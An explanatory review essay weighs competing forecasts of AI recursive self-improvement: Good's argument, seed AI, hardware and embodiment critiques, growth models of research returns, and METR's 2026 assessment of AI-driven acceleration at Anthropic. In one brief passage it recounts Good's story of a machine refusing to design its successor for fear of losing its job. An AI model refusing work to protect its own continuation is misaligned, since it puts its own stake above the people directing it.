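# Recursive self-improvement, hardware limits and embodied cognition: competing expectations of AI progress

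## What do the competing views claim?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. Some forecasters hold the explosion view, which is that AI able to do AI research will start this process, and that the process will accelerate and take AI far beyond human ability. Two groups of critics disagree, for different reasons. On the hardware-limits view, the physical and economic limits of computing will stop or slow the growth. On the embodied view, intelligence depends on a particular body and environment, so a better "brain" alone gains little.

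Compute is the amount of computation available for training AI, running it or experimenting with it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all tasks, though writers disagree on whether physical tasks count. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. These last two terms are loose enough that the economics writer Noah Smith could claim in his newsletter Noahpinion in 2026 that AGI or superintelligence "is certainly here" and add that the world remains much the same. Most of the writers discussed below would deny that either has arrived.

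### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, made the classic argument for the explosion view in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine, now called a superintelligence, as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He stated the argument in a few lines. The fuller version below includes one step he left unstated.

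1. People can build a machine with ordinary human intellectual ability.
2. If they can, then for about double the cost they can probably build an ultraintelligent one.
3. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
4. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
5. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
6. (Unstated.) Those machines can design better ones again, and the gains do not peter out.
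7. Conclusion: there will be an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

The definition and the remark about design are hard to dispute, but the premise about cost is an empirical guess. Good needed it to answer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would not be worth the cost, but argued that going beyond that level would be cheap.

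He explained why in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so the hard part is presumably building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and "the baby Newton" only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Evolutionary time is a loose guide to engineering cost, though, and his estimate of the extra cost of the last step rose from a small percentage in 1962 to a doubling by 1965.

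Good's argument depends even more on an unstated assumption that each machine can design one much better than itself, and that the next improvement will come as easily. This does not follow from the premise that a machine beats every human engineer at design, which implies only that it will produce better machines than they do. Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the improvements can also shrink at each round and add up to very little.

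Good also discussed a story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment, so that its hardware would grow along with its intelligence.

### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this into a claim about software. He says he coined the term "seed AI" in 1998. In a November 1999 mailing-list message, he described a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it either reached the limits of the available hardware or became clever enough to create nanotechnology and so make its own hardware.

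Good's machines had to be built in succession, at great expense. In Yudkowsky's version, a program rewrites itself without waiting for new machines, so it could improve very quickly. Good also expected hardware to improve as part of the process, whereas Yudkowsky treats it as a limit that stops the software from improving further, at least for a time. The claim that chips have stopped improving is therefore a direct objection to Good's version. To challenge Yudkowsky's version, a critic must also show that better software cannot get much more out of existing chips.

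In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky argued that once an AI has even primitive intelligence, that intelligence becomes a tool for building more. He reserved the term "true" recursive self-improvement for a later stage, after the AI has acquired substantial general intelligence and understanding of itself.

The term "recursive self-improvement" is now used more broadly. A large language model, which consists mostly of numbers produced by training, can help make its successor, though it does not edit its own source code. *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes from a Harvard course taught by Boaz Barak, gives as examples optimising architectures, generating training data and automating research. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the idea, reasonably asks what the "self" now refers to. Today's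 agents are many running copies of one trained model, and he doubts that they supply the variety that a runaway process would need.

*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) lists three conditions the loop must meet for the wider usage to support Good's conclusion. The loop must be closed, so that models keep producing further models; it must amplify itself, so that each model yields a bigger improvement than the last; and it must not lose efficiency to friction. Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, thinks models will become central to their own development but still expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential. So AI can speed up AI research a lot without causing an intelligence explosion.

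### The case from hardware and the case from the body

Dettmers (2025) makes the hardware-limits case in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, arguing that computation is physical and that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. He says that improvements in graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) used to supply that growth, but that their performance per unit of cost peaked around 2018, leaving perhaps one or two more years of scaling. He argues that a superintelligence would face the same limits, so it would fill gaps in what AI can do rather than start runaway self-improvement.

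Hardware, now cited as a limit on AI progress, was once used to argue that superhuman AI was coming. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the expected growth in computing power, and so thought superhuman AI likely within the first third of the twenty-first century.

The embodied view entered AI forecasting most directly through "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", a 2017 essay by François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library. Chollet argued that intelligence depends on particular senses and limbs, a particular environment and upbringing, and a particular problem to solve, so nobody can raise it indefinitely by tuning the brain. In his view, it grows only when mind, body and surroundings develop together, and most of what people call human intelligence is outside the brain, in tools and culture.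 Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

Something like this worry is as old as Good's argument. An editor's note printed at the end of Good's 1962 essay suggests that on some very hard problems human scientists might keep an advantage, because they can draw clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language. (The editor had psychical research in mind.)

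### Five questions

This debate involves at least five questions, and a person can answer each without settling the rest. Much of the confusion comes from treating them as one question with two answers.

1. Are the returns to self-improvement high enough? A better AI is a better researcher, which speeds up the next improvement. But the easy improvements go first, which slows it down. An explosion needs the speeding-up to win.
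2. Does hardware bind? Researchers, human or artificial, may be able to go on improving software with the chips they have, or they may stall without more compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts the stakes plainly: if a software-only explosion is possible, hardware constraints will not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.
3. Is intelligence general? One ability may serve for many kinds of problem, or each intelligent system may be a specialist in its own niche, with humans as specialists in being human.
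4. Does it need a body? This asks whether thinking itself requires limbs and senses. Whether people would like their AI to have hands, for the washing-up, is a separate matter.
5. How much must an AI learn by acting in the world? An AI with no body may still have to wait for the results of experiments or sales, while a robot might learn most of what it needs in simulation. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the case for a heavy dependence. Tom Reed argues that a system gets good at solving problems only with access to a source of them, and that slow, step-by-step dealing with the real world is the only such source. If he is right, companies could automate AI research completely and still not get an all-round superintelligence soon afterwards.

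The table gives the answers of six authors, two of whom have not been mentioned yet. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who has long argued that intelligence has to rest on sensing and acting. Ramez Naam is a technologist and writer who looks at current measures of AI progress for signs of an intelligence explosion and finds none. A blank cell means that the author's argument does not depend on that question.

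| | Returns high enough? | Does hardware bind? | Is intelligence general? | Does it need a body? | How much learning by acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | No ceiling expected; machines design larger, cheaper machines | Yes, by definition of the machine | No, though a robot body would ease its education | Some; it learns much as a child does |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Only in the end, and far above human level | Yes, for the kinds of pattern the real world contains | No, though something like senses may matter | Some, perhaps days and not decades |
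| Chollet | No; bottlenecks keep progress linear or S-shaped | | No | Yes | A great deal, including upbringing and culture |
| Dettmers | No; steady gains need exponential resources | Yes, by about 2027 | | | A great deal for physical tasks, at too high a price |
| Brooks | | | | Yes | A great deal |
| Naam | Not on the evidence so far | | | | |

Chollet and Dettmers both reject the explosion, but their views have little else in common. Dettmers criticizes people in the San Francisco Bay Area for leaving physical tasks out of their definition of AGI, and he insists on including them. This sets a higher bar for AGI, but it does not commit him to the claim that a mind without a body cannot think. His argument about chips would still hold if such minds were easy to make. Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, so a machine could satisfy it and still fail Dettmers's test because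 it could not perform physical tasks.

One can accept the hardware limits and reject embodiment, or just as coherently do the reverse. In the first case, a program without a body might become an excellent scientist, perhaps better than any human, and then stall because the next step needs more compute than anyone can buy. In the second, chips could keep getting cheaper for decades, but a program running on them would gain little because it lacked a life in the world, not processing power. A much more efficient chip would weaken Dettmers's position without affecting Chollet's, while a program that carried its skill into unfamiliar domains without a body would weaken only Chollet's. The two positions overlap on the cost of physical data. Dettmers thinks that robots improve with more data much as language models do, but that collecting data in the physical world costs too much.

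The two camps' arguments against the explosion view are independent, so refuting one does not refute the other. Even if both are wrong, the returns to research could still be too low to produce an explosion.

### A limit and a nearby limit

Nobody in this dispute thinks that intelligence can grow forever. Yudkowsky grants that the smartest mind cannot expand faster than light and will eventually run out of atoms and usable energy. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, he objects to the inference people draw from such limits, which he calls "bounded, therefore harmless". He compares it to the case of a supernova, whose heat is finite but still too great for a fireproof suit to offer any protection.

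Calling self-improvement bounded means only that the ability of self-improving AI has a finite ceiling. To rule out superintelligence, a critic must also show that this ceiling is close to the ability of the best human researchers at designing AI. (Treating ability as one number is a simplification, and one that Chollet would object to.) Showing that growth follows an S-shaped curve is not enough, since the curve has the same shape whether it flattens at 1.2 times human ability or at a thousand times. For Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, and the improvement may stop there. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes growth that heads for infinity at a fixed date from growth that is merely faster than exponential, which would still be dramatic.

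Arguments from the human brain are weak here. Dettmers argues that human brains cannot get bigger because a pregnant woman's gut could not deliver enough energy for two larger ones. Good, in a 1962 footnote, guessed that neurons may be as small as noise allows, and heads as large as they can get before people become top-heavy. Even if all of this is true, it explains only why H is where it is. It gives no reason to put K nearby, because a data centre is not limited by how much energy a gut can deliver or how large a head a body can carry.

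Dettmers separately argues that digital computers are approaching physical limits of their own. The limit he describes is close to the performance of today's chips. Whether it is also close to human ability depends on how much intelligence can run on very large numbers of chips of that quality, programmed better than they are now.

Chollet has since argued for a ceiling close to human level, in a post that Alex Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. On his account, intelligence is a ratio that measures how efficiently a system converts what it is given into skill. He argues that this ratio has an optimum, and that raising it is like making a ball rounder, where further improvement is marginal past some point. This is the right kind of claim to set against Good, but it still needs evidence that human intelligence is already near the optimum. It also leaves open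 what an equally efficient system could do with far more memory and speed.

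## When would self-improvement speed up, and when would it fade?

Good's argument depends on improvements not petering out, but he gave no reason to expect this. Economists who study innovation normally work out what this would take by comparing the increase in difficulty from one improvement to the next with the extra research that the first improvement makes possible.

### A model with one unknown

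Let S stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much research AI can do on a given set of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or researchers who are better or faster by an equivalent amount. Let E stand for all the research effort that has ever gone into the software. The model assumes that

S = E^r

where r is the returns to software research: the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. At r = 2, doubling the effort quadruples S. At r = 0.7, it multiplies S by only 1.6.

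Now let AI do all the research, on a stock of chips that never grows. Better software means proportionally more research each month, so the monthly effort is proportional to S. To double S, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But AI now supplies effort at twice the rate. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

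times as long as the last. (Calculus gives the same result. If dE/dt is proportional to S, then dS/dt is proportional to S^(2 − 1/r), and the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r).) When r is above 1 the doublings get shorter and progress speeds up. When r is below 1 they get longer. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes 6 months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better.

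| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 8 days | 20 months | 20.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months | never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 87 months | 27 years | never |

At r = 2, the doublings take 6 months, then 4.2, 3, 2.1 and so on. The infinite series adds up to about 20.5 months, including 14.5 for the doublings after the first.

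Even in the bottom row, progress is far from stagnant. If a human team of constant size did the research instead, with the same r of 0.7 and the same time for the first doubling, its tenth doubling would take about 3,700 years. So if a critic shows that r is below 1, it follows that progress slows down after AI takes over the research, but AI could still have sped it up enormously.

### Why S does not reach infinity

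Ord interprets models that give infinite results as meaning only that the curve may fit for a while, just as an exponential curve fits the early growth of many things that later level off.

Self-improvement cannot speed up forever, and one reason is that software has a ceiling. No program will ever make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model this by subtracting a fixed amount from r at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 33 doublings away (a factor of ten billion), r drops below 1 after the sixth doubling. By then the software is about 60 times better than at the start, and it keeps improving after that, but more and more slowly.

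The height of the ceiling is largely guesswork, though. Davidson and Houlden put it between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the software of the first AI that can replace every human AI researcher. They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations, and assume that training such an AI will take 10^28. That leaves four factors of ten before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They add more because, they argue, people do not learn very efficiently either. An expert spends at most eight hours a day on relevant material, and perhaps far fewer. Much of that material is badly explained, and the expert dies before seeing much data.

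The model also needs a correction for crowding. A thousand researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply the exponent by a number p, so that each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The table above uses p = 1, but their middle assumptions imply p = 0.3. At r = 2, the infinite series of doublings then takes 61 months instead of 20.5. At r = 0.7, the tenth doubling takes 13 months instead of 87. Crowding thus weakens both the acceleration in the first case and the slowdown in the second, and the two would look rather alike for the first few years.

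### Estimates of r

In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) try to measure r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of researchers as a stand-in for effort. If software efficiency doubles twice while the number of researchers doubles once, r is 2. They cite, for example, OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to run image recognition at a constant standard fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled every 15 months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

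Davidson and Houlden then put a number on it. Their estimate goes through six steps:

1. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, has the best figures, on the training of image-recognition systems. Training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, so r = 1.4.
2. Efficient training also makes it possible to train a more capable model with the same chips. This doubles the estimate to 2.8.
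3. Developers improve models after the main training run, for instance by fine-tuning and better prompting. r rises to 4.
4. Past researchers had more compute for experiments every year. AI on a fixed stock of chips would not, so r falls to 3.
5. Past researchers could also pick the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware made available. Without new hardware, r falls to 1.7.
6. Returns get worse as software nears its ceiling. By 2030 this takes r down to 1.2.

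The final figure is close to the first only because large upward and downward adjustments happen to cancel. Without step 2, it would be about 0.6 and progress would fade, while without step 5 it would be about 2.1 and progress would accelerate sharply. Davidson and Houlden base their factor of 2 for step 2 on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

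They acknowledge this and give a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of the median of 1.2 to three times the median. On that range, the chance that r starts above 1 is about 60%.

Other estimates of r do not narrow the range much. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and find ranges that straddle 1, though they note that the underlying measures of research input and output are very imperfect. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises a survey of ways to estimate the returns, reports that high-frequency data on software research are rare. It also cautions that the simple model can overstate the case for an explosion.

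### Does linear progress need exponential resources?

Dettmers's rule is that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, and he treats it as a reason to expect no explosion. But the rule also holds in the explosion model. If we measure progress in doublings of S, ten doublings require 32 times the cumulative effort at r = 2 and about 20,000 times at r = 0.7. In both cases, the required effort grows exponentially with the number of doublings, so the rule can't be used to predict whether software progress will explode or fade.

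The pace of self-improvement depends on whether AI progress adds research effort as fast as further progress requires it. After ten doublings, AI does 1,024 times as much research per month as at the start. That is far more than enough if total research must grow 32-fold, but far too little if it must grow 20,000-fold. Both camps accept that returns diminish but disagree about how steeply, and a general law about exponential resources does not settle that.

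The rule also depends on how one measures progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating. Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a given opponent.

Dettmers could better reply that the resources he has in mind are physical, and software cannot double the number of chips or power stations. If software research itself needs ever more chips, AI researchers will multiply but then have to wait for them. His rule could then prevent an intelligence explosion, because it applies to an input that the self-improvement loop does not supply.

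### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI research uses two main inputs, compute for experiments and the labour of thinking up and interpreting them. Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research output R, given compute C and labour L, is

R = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes: clever planning can largely make up for missing experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one makes the other nearly useless. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of C × L. Suppose compute stays fixed and AI raises research labour 1,000-fold:

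| σ | Output from 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.9 | 17-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | none |
| 2 | 266-fold | none |

If σ is 0.5, having a thousand times as many researchers would only double output, and hiring more would add nothing. In that case the hardware-limits view is right, even though the software could in principle get much better. Any σ below 1 caps what extra thinking can achieve, but at 0.9 the cap is 512 times present output. The hardware-limits view therefore depends on σ being well below 1.

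Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1, and all of their results here depend on that assumption. They imagine an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. With their middle values, this speeds up software progress about 15-fold, with a factor of 5.5 from the faster thinking and 2.8 from the extra copies, which add less because they get in each other's way. Their simulations use a lower median speed-up of 8-fold, with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy gains. The simulations give roughly a 60% chance that software alone produces three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in one year, and a 20% chance that it produces ten.

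Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what AI companies bought. They collected 27 company-years of data on headcounts, wages, compute prices and estimated computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, so the better the two substitute for each other, the more companies should have increased their compute per employee.

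In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for an explosion depends on σ. When σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1. When σ is below 1, compute limits what additional labour can achieve, and an explosion requires each advance to make the next proportional advance easier to find. But in that case human researchers would produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

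They estimated σ in two ways. When they measured compute in ordinary units, they got 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. When they measured it by how many frontier experiments the company could run (training runs near the size of its largest models), they got −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make compute and labour perfect complements.

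The results clash because computation got cheaper per unit while frontier experiments got more expensive. Companies bought far more computation as its price fell, which looks like substitution. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of testing an idea at their scale rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for these tests, which looks like complementarity.

Neither estimate deserves much trust. Controlling for the size of training runs changed the simple version's result, which should not happen if that version is right. The frontier version is worse because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they admit that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute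 on both sides of the equation, so part of the very close fit comes from how they built the data. Finally, if extra staff added nothing without extra frontier experiments, the companies wasted a decade of hiring, which seems unlikely.

Better data would not settle which way of counting experiments applies once AI does the research. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made experiments cheaper, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them. Whitfill and Wu answer, in effect, that better algorithms also make the frontier model more capable for the same compute, so the number of experiments at its scale stays the same. Both are correct, and how much compute limits progress depends on how much a researcher can learn about large models from small ones. If lessons from runs a thousand times smaller carry over, compute is a weak bottleneck. If important ideas fail or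 appear only at full size, it is a tight one, because even a very clever AI would have to wait for chips to test them.

### What the loop has to pay back

Whitfill and Wu are also among the authors of a newer model that avoids having to know σ. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

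- the return to research, i.e. how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort (in essence, r again, with compute for experiments counted as part of the effort);
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples, so the return to research is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. A model gains about 4.5 points each time its training compute doubles, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. The gain from compute follows Dettmers's rule in current data, since equal multiples of compute add equal numbers of points.

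Each additional ECI point therefore takes about 15% more research effort. The loop keeps accelerating if each point also makes AI a better research assistant, by enough to add at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

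This is useful mainly for showing what to measure, because the verdict depends on uncertain estimates. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting improvements at every stage of development. If that figure replaces the tripling and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and the 9% return exceeds it. But if the true productivity gain was twofold, which is nearer to what other surveys report, the return was only about 4% a point, below both thresholds. Averaging over 16 points also hides the trend. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

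A loop that passes the test may pass it only briefly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that process by a factor of 1,000, the total still falls by only about half, because the other process uses as much as before. (The arithmetic is the same as in the σ = 0.5 row above.) The paper calls this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI works through the parts of the job it is good at, then stalls on the rest. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

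All this holds the number of chips fixed, but real companies buy more. More capable AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of the model but do not quantify it. They expect it to work more slowly than the software loop. The chip loop makes acceleration easier, by an amount that depends on how many chips the industry can make and power.

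### How long one round takes

The equations so far assume that every improvement feeds back at once. In reality, AI improves in rounds, because someone has to design, train and deploy each model before it can help build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one round the generation time, and finds that it determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, passing every finite level before some fixed date.

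Each round of self-improvement brings a finite gain, so AI could pass every level by a fixed date only if it completed infinitely many rounds before then. The generation times must therefore add up to a finite number, which requires them to shrink towards zero fast enough. If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, all of them would fit within 2 years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly, and their total grows without limit. The size of each gain hardly matters, as long as the total gain has no upper bound.

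In the first table, at r = 2, the fourth doubling takes 2.1 months and the tenth takes 8 days. If training a new model takes at least three months, new models can't appear that quickly. Several doublings would have to arrive together in one better model, so progress would come in steps rather than a smooth curve. Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Some rounds of improvement are short. Rewriting the software around a model, for example, can take seconds, but such rounds cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research and would soon run out of improvements. Better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades.

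If each round of self-improvement must take some minimum time, AI's ability cannot become infinite in a finite time, but it can still grow very fast. For example, if each round doubles AI's ability and takes the minimum time of one month, ability grows exponentially, by a factor of 4,096 a year. Ord finds it plausible that growth would first be exponential at human speed, then faster than exponential while AI shortens the rounds, then exponential again at a much steeper rate set by machine speed, and would finally level off.

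Ord also concludes that no measurement over a few years can confirm or rule out an asymptote in growth, because that depends on the whole future course of the returns and generation times. This weakens every estimate in this section. A value of r above 1 today, or a loop that passes the test of Cunningham and colleagues, is evidence of an acceleration that may last or may stop after two rounds. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which they could do now and which would show how far the rounds still have to shrink.

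### A loop that leaks

Lambert calls the process lossy self-improvement because he expects the loop to lose too much at each turn for progress to keep accelerating. His main reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are already good at lowering a single error measure on a test set, but people often don't find the resulting model more useful. The best researchers are valuable because they get many ideas to work together in one model. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one, he estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. He also expects more repetition and waste as companies add agents.

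The models already include most of these frictions. Waste among many agents corresponds to a low p. Narrow automation produces a growth spurt, and the gap between test scores and usefulness weakens the link from better algorithms to more capable AI. Lambert is therefore arguing about how large these known effects are, but he does not estimate them. He also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen cited the fall in patents per head since the nineteenth century in support. This supports diminishing returns, which nobody in this debate denies.

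Friction alone does not prevent acceleration either. A loop can waste most of its effort and still speed up if the rest yields more than the next improvement requires. Estimates of r come from real research groups, so they already include a good deal of loss from duplicated work, failed experiments and meetings. Lambert's argument holds only if AI agents lose more effort than these human groups did. This is plausible, since a thousand copies of one model are likely to have the same ideas and blind spots, but it is an empirical question.

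The most direct test would be an experiment inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and note that AI labour would be cheaper to vary than human labour. If ten times as many agents on the same chips produced only slightly more progress, the result would confirm the leak Lambert describes and measure its size. Outsiders can look for a change in the pace of discovery. METR's *Notes*, short research updates from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, include two attempts from 2026. One searches public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of acceleration. The other separates human from AI contributions to a public contest in training a small language model as fast as possible.

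Such contests can test the claim about waste better than the claim about narrowness, because each contest has a single score, and Lambert already grants that agents are good at raising one. To counter his claim about narrowness, agents would have to combine many improvements into a complete new model, without a human researcher to make them work together. Users would have to prefer that model, and it would have to be better at building the next one.

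## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the non-profit published on 5 November 2026 after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. Most of the METR staff who worked on it think Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because of AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

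### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, headcounts, staff surveys, line-of-code counts and records of spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

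Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's main result is that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic's models gained about as many points as they had in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

That interval does not cover every source of doubt. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. METR is less certain than its statistics imply, and would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The ratio also depends heavily on where one puts the bend in the line. Anthropic had earlier made a similar two-piece fit for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The summary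 *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that the ratio in that fit ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which earlier model marked the bend.

The result also depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models. Mowshowitz notes that without them, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

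METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in pace, although other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without that help the pace would be about 1.2, so AI would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, on top of whatever help it already gave before October 2025.

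AI now helps AI research mostly by assisting human researchers. METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

METR gives reasons it could be wrong in either direction. It may overstate the acceleration because the AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to verify, because things other than AI also improved Anthropic's research, or because the company progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later pace look fast. It may understate the acceleration because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The team also disagreed internally. They would have been surprised beforehand by a marked acceleration,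 since returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

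Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and fast progress appeals to investors. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free access to their models. Neither fact shows that the estimate is wrong, and some evidence suggests that METR did not simply repeat what Anthropic wanted to publish. In August, Anthropic had said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and said that the public document understated the acceleration.

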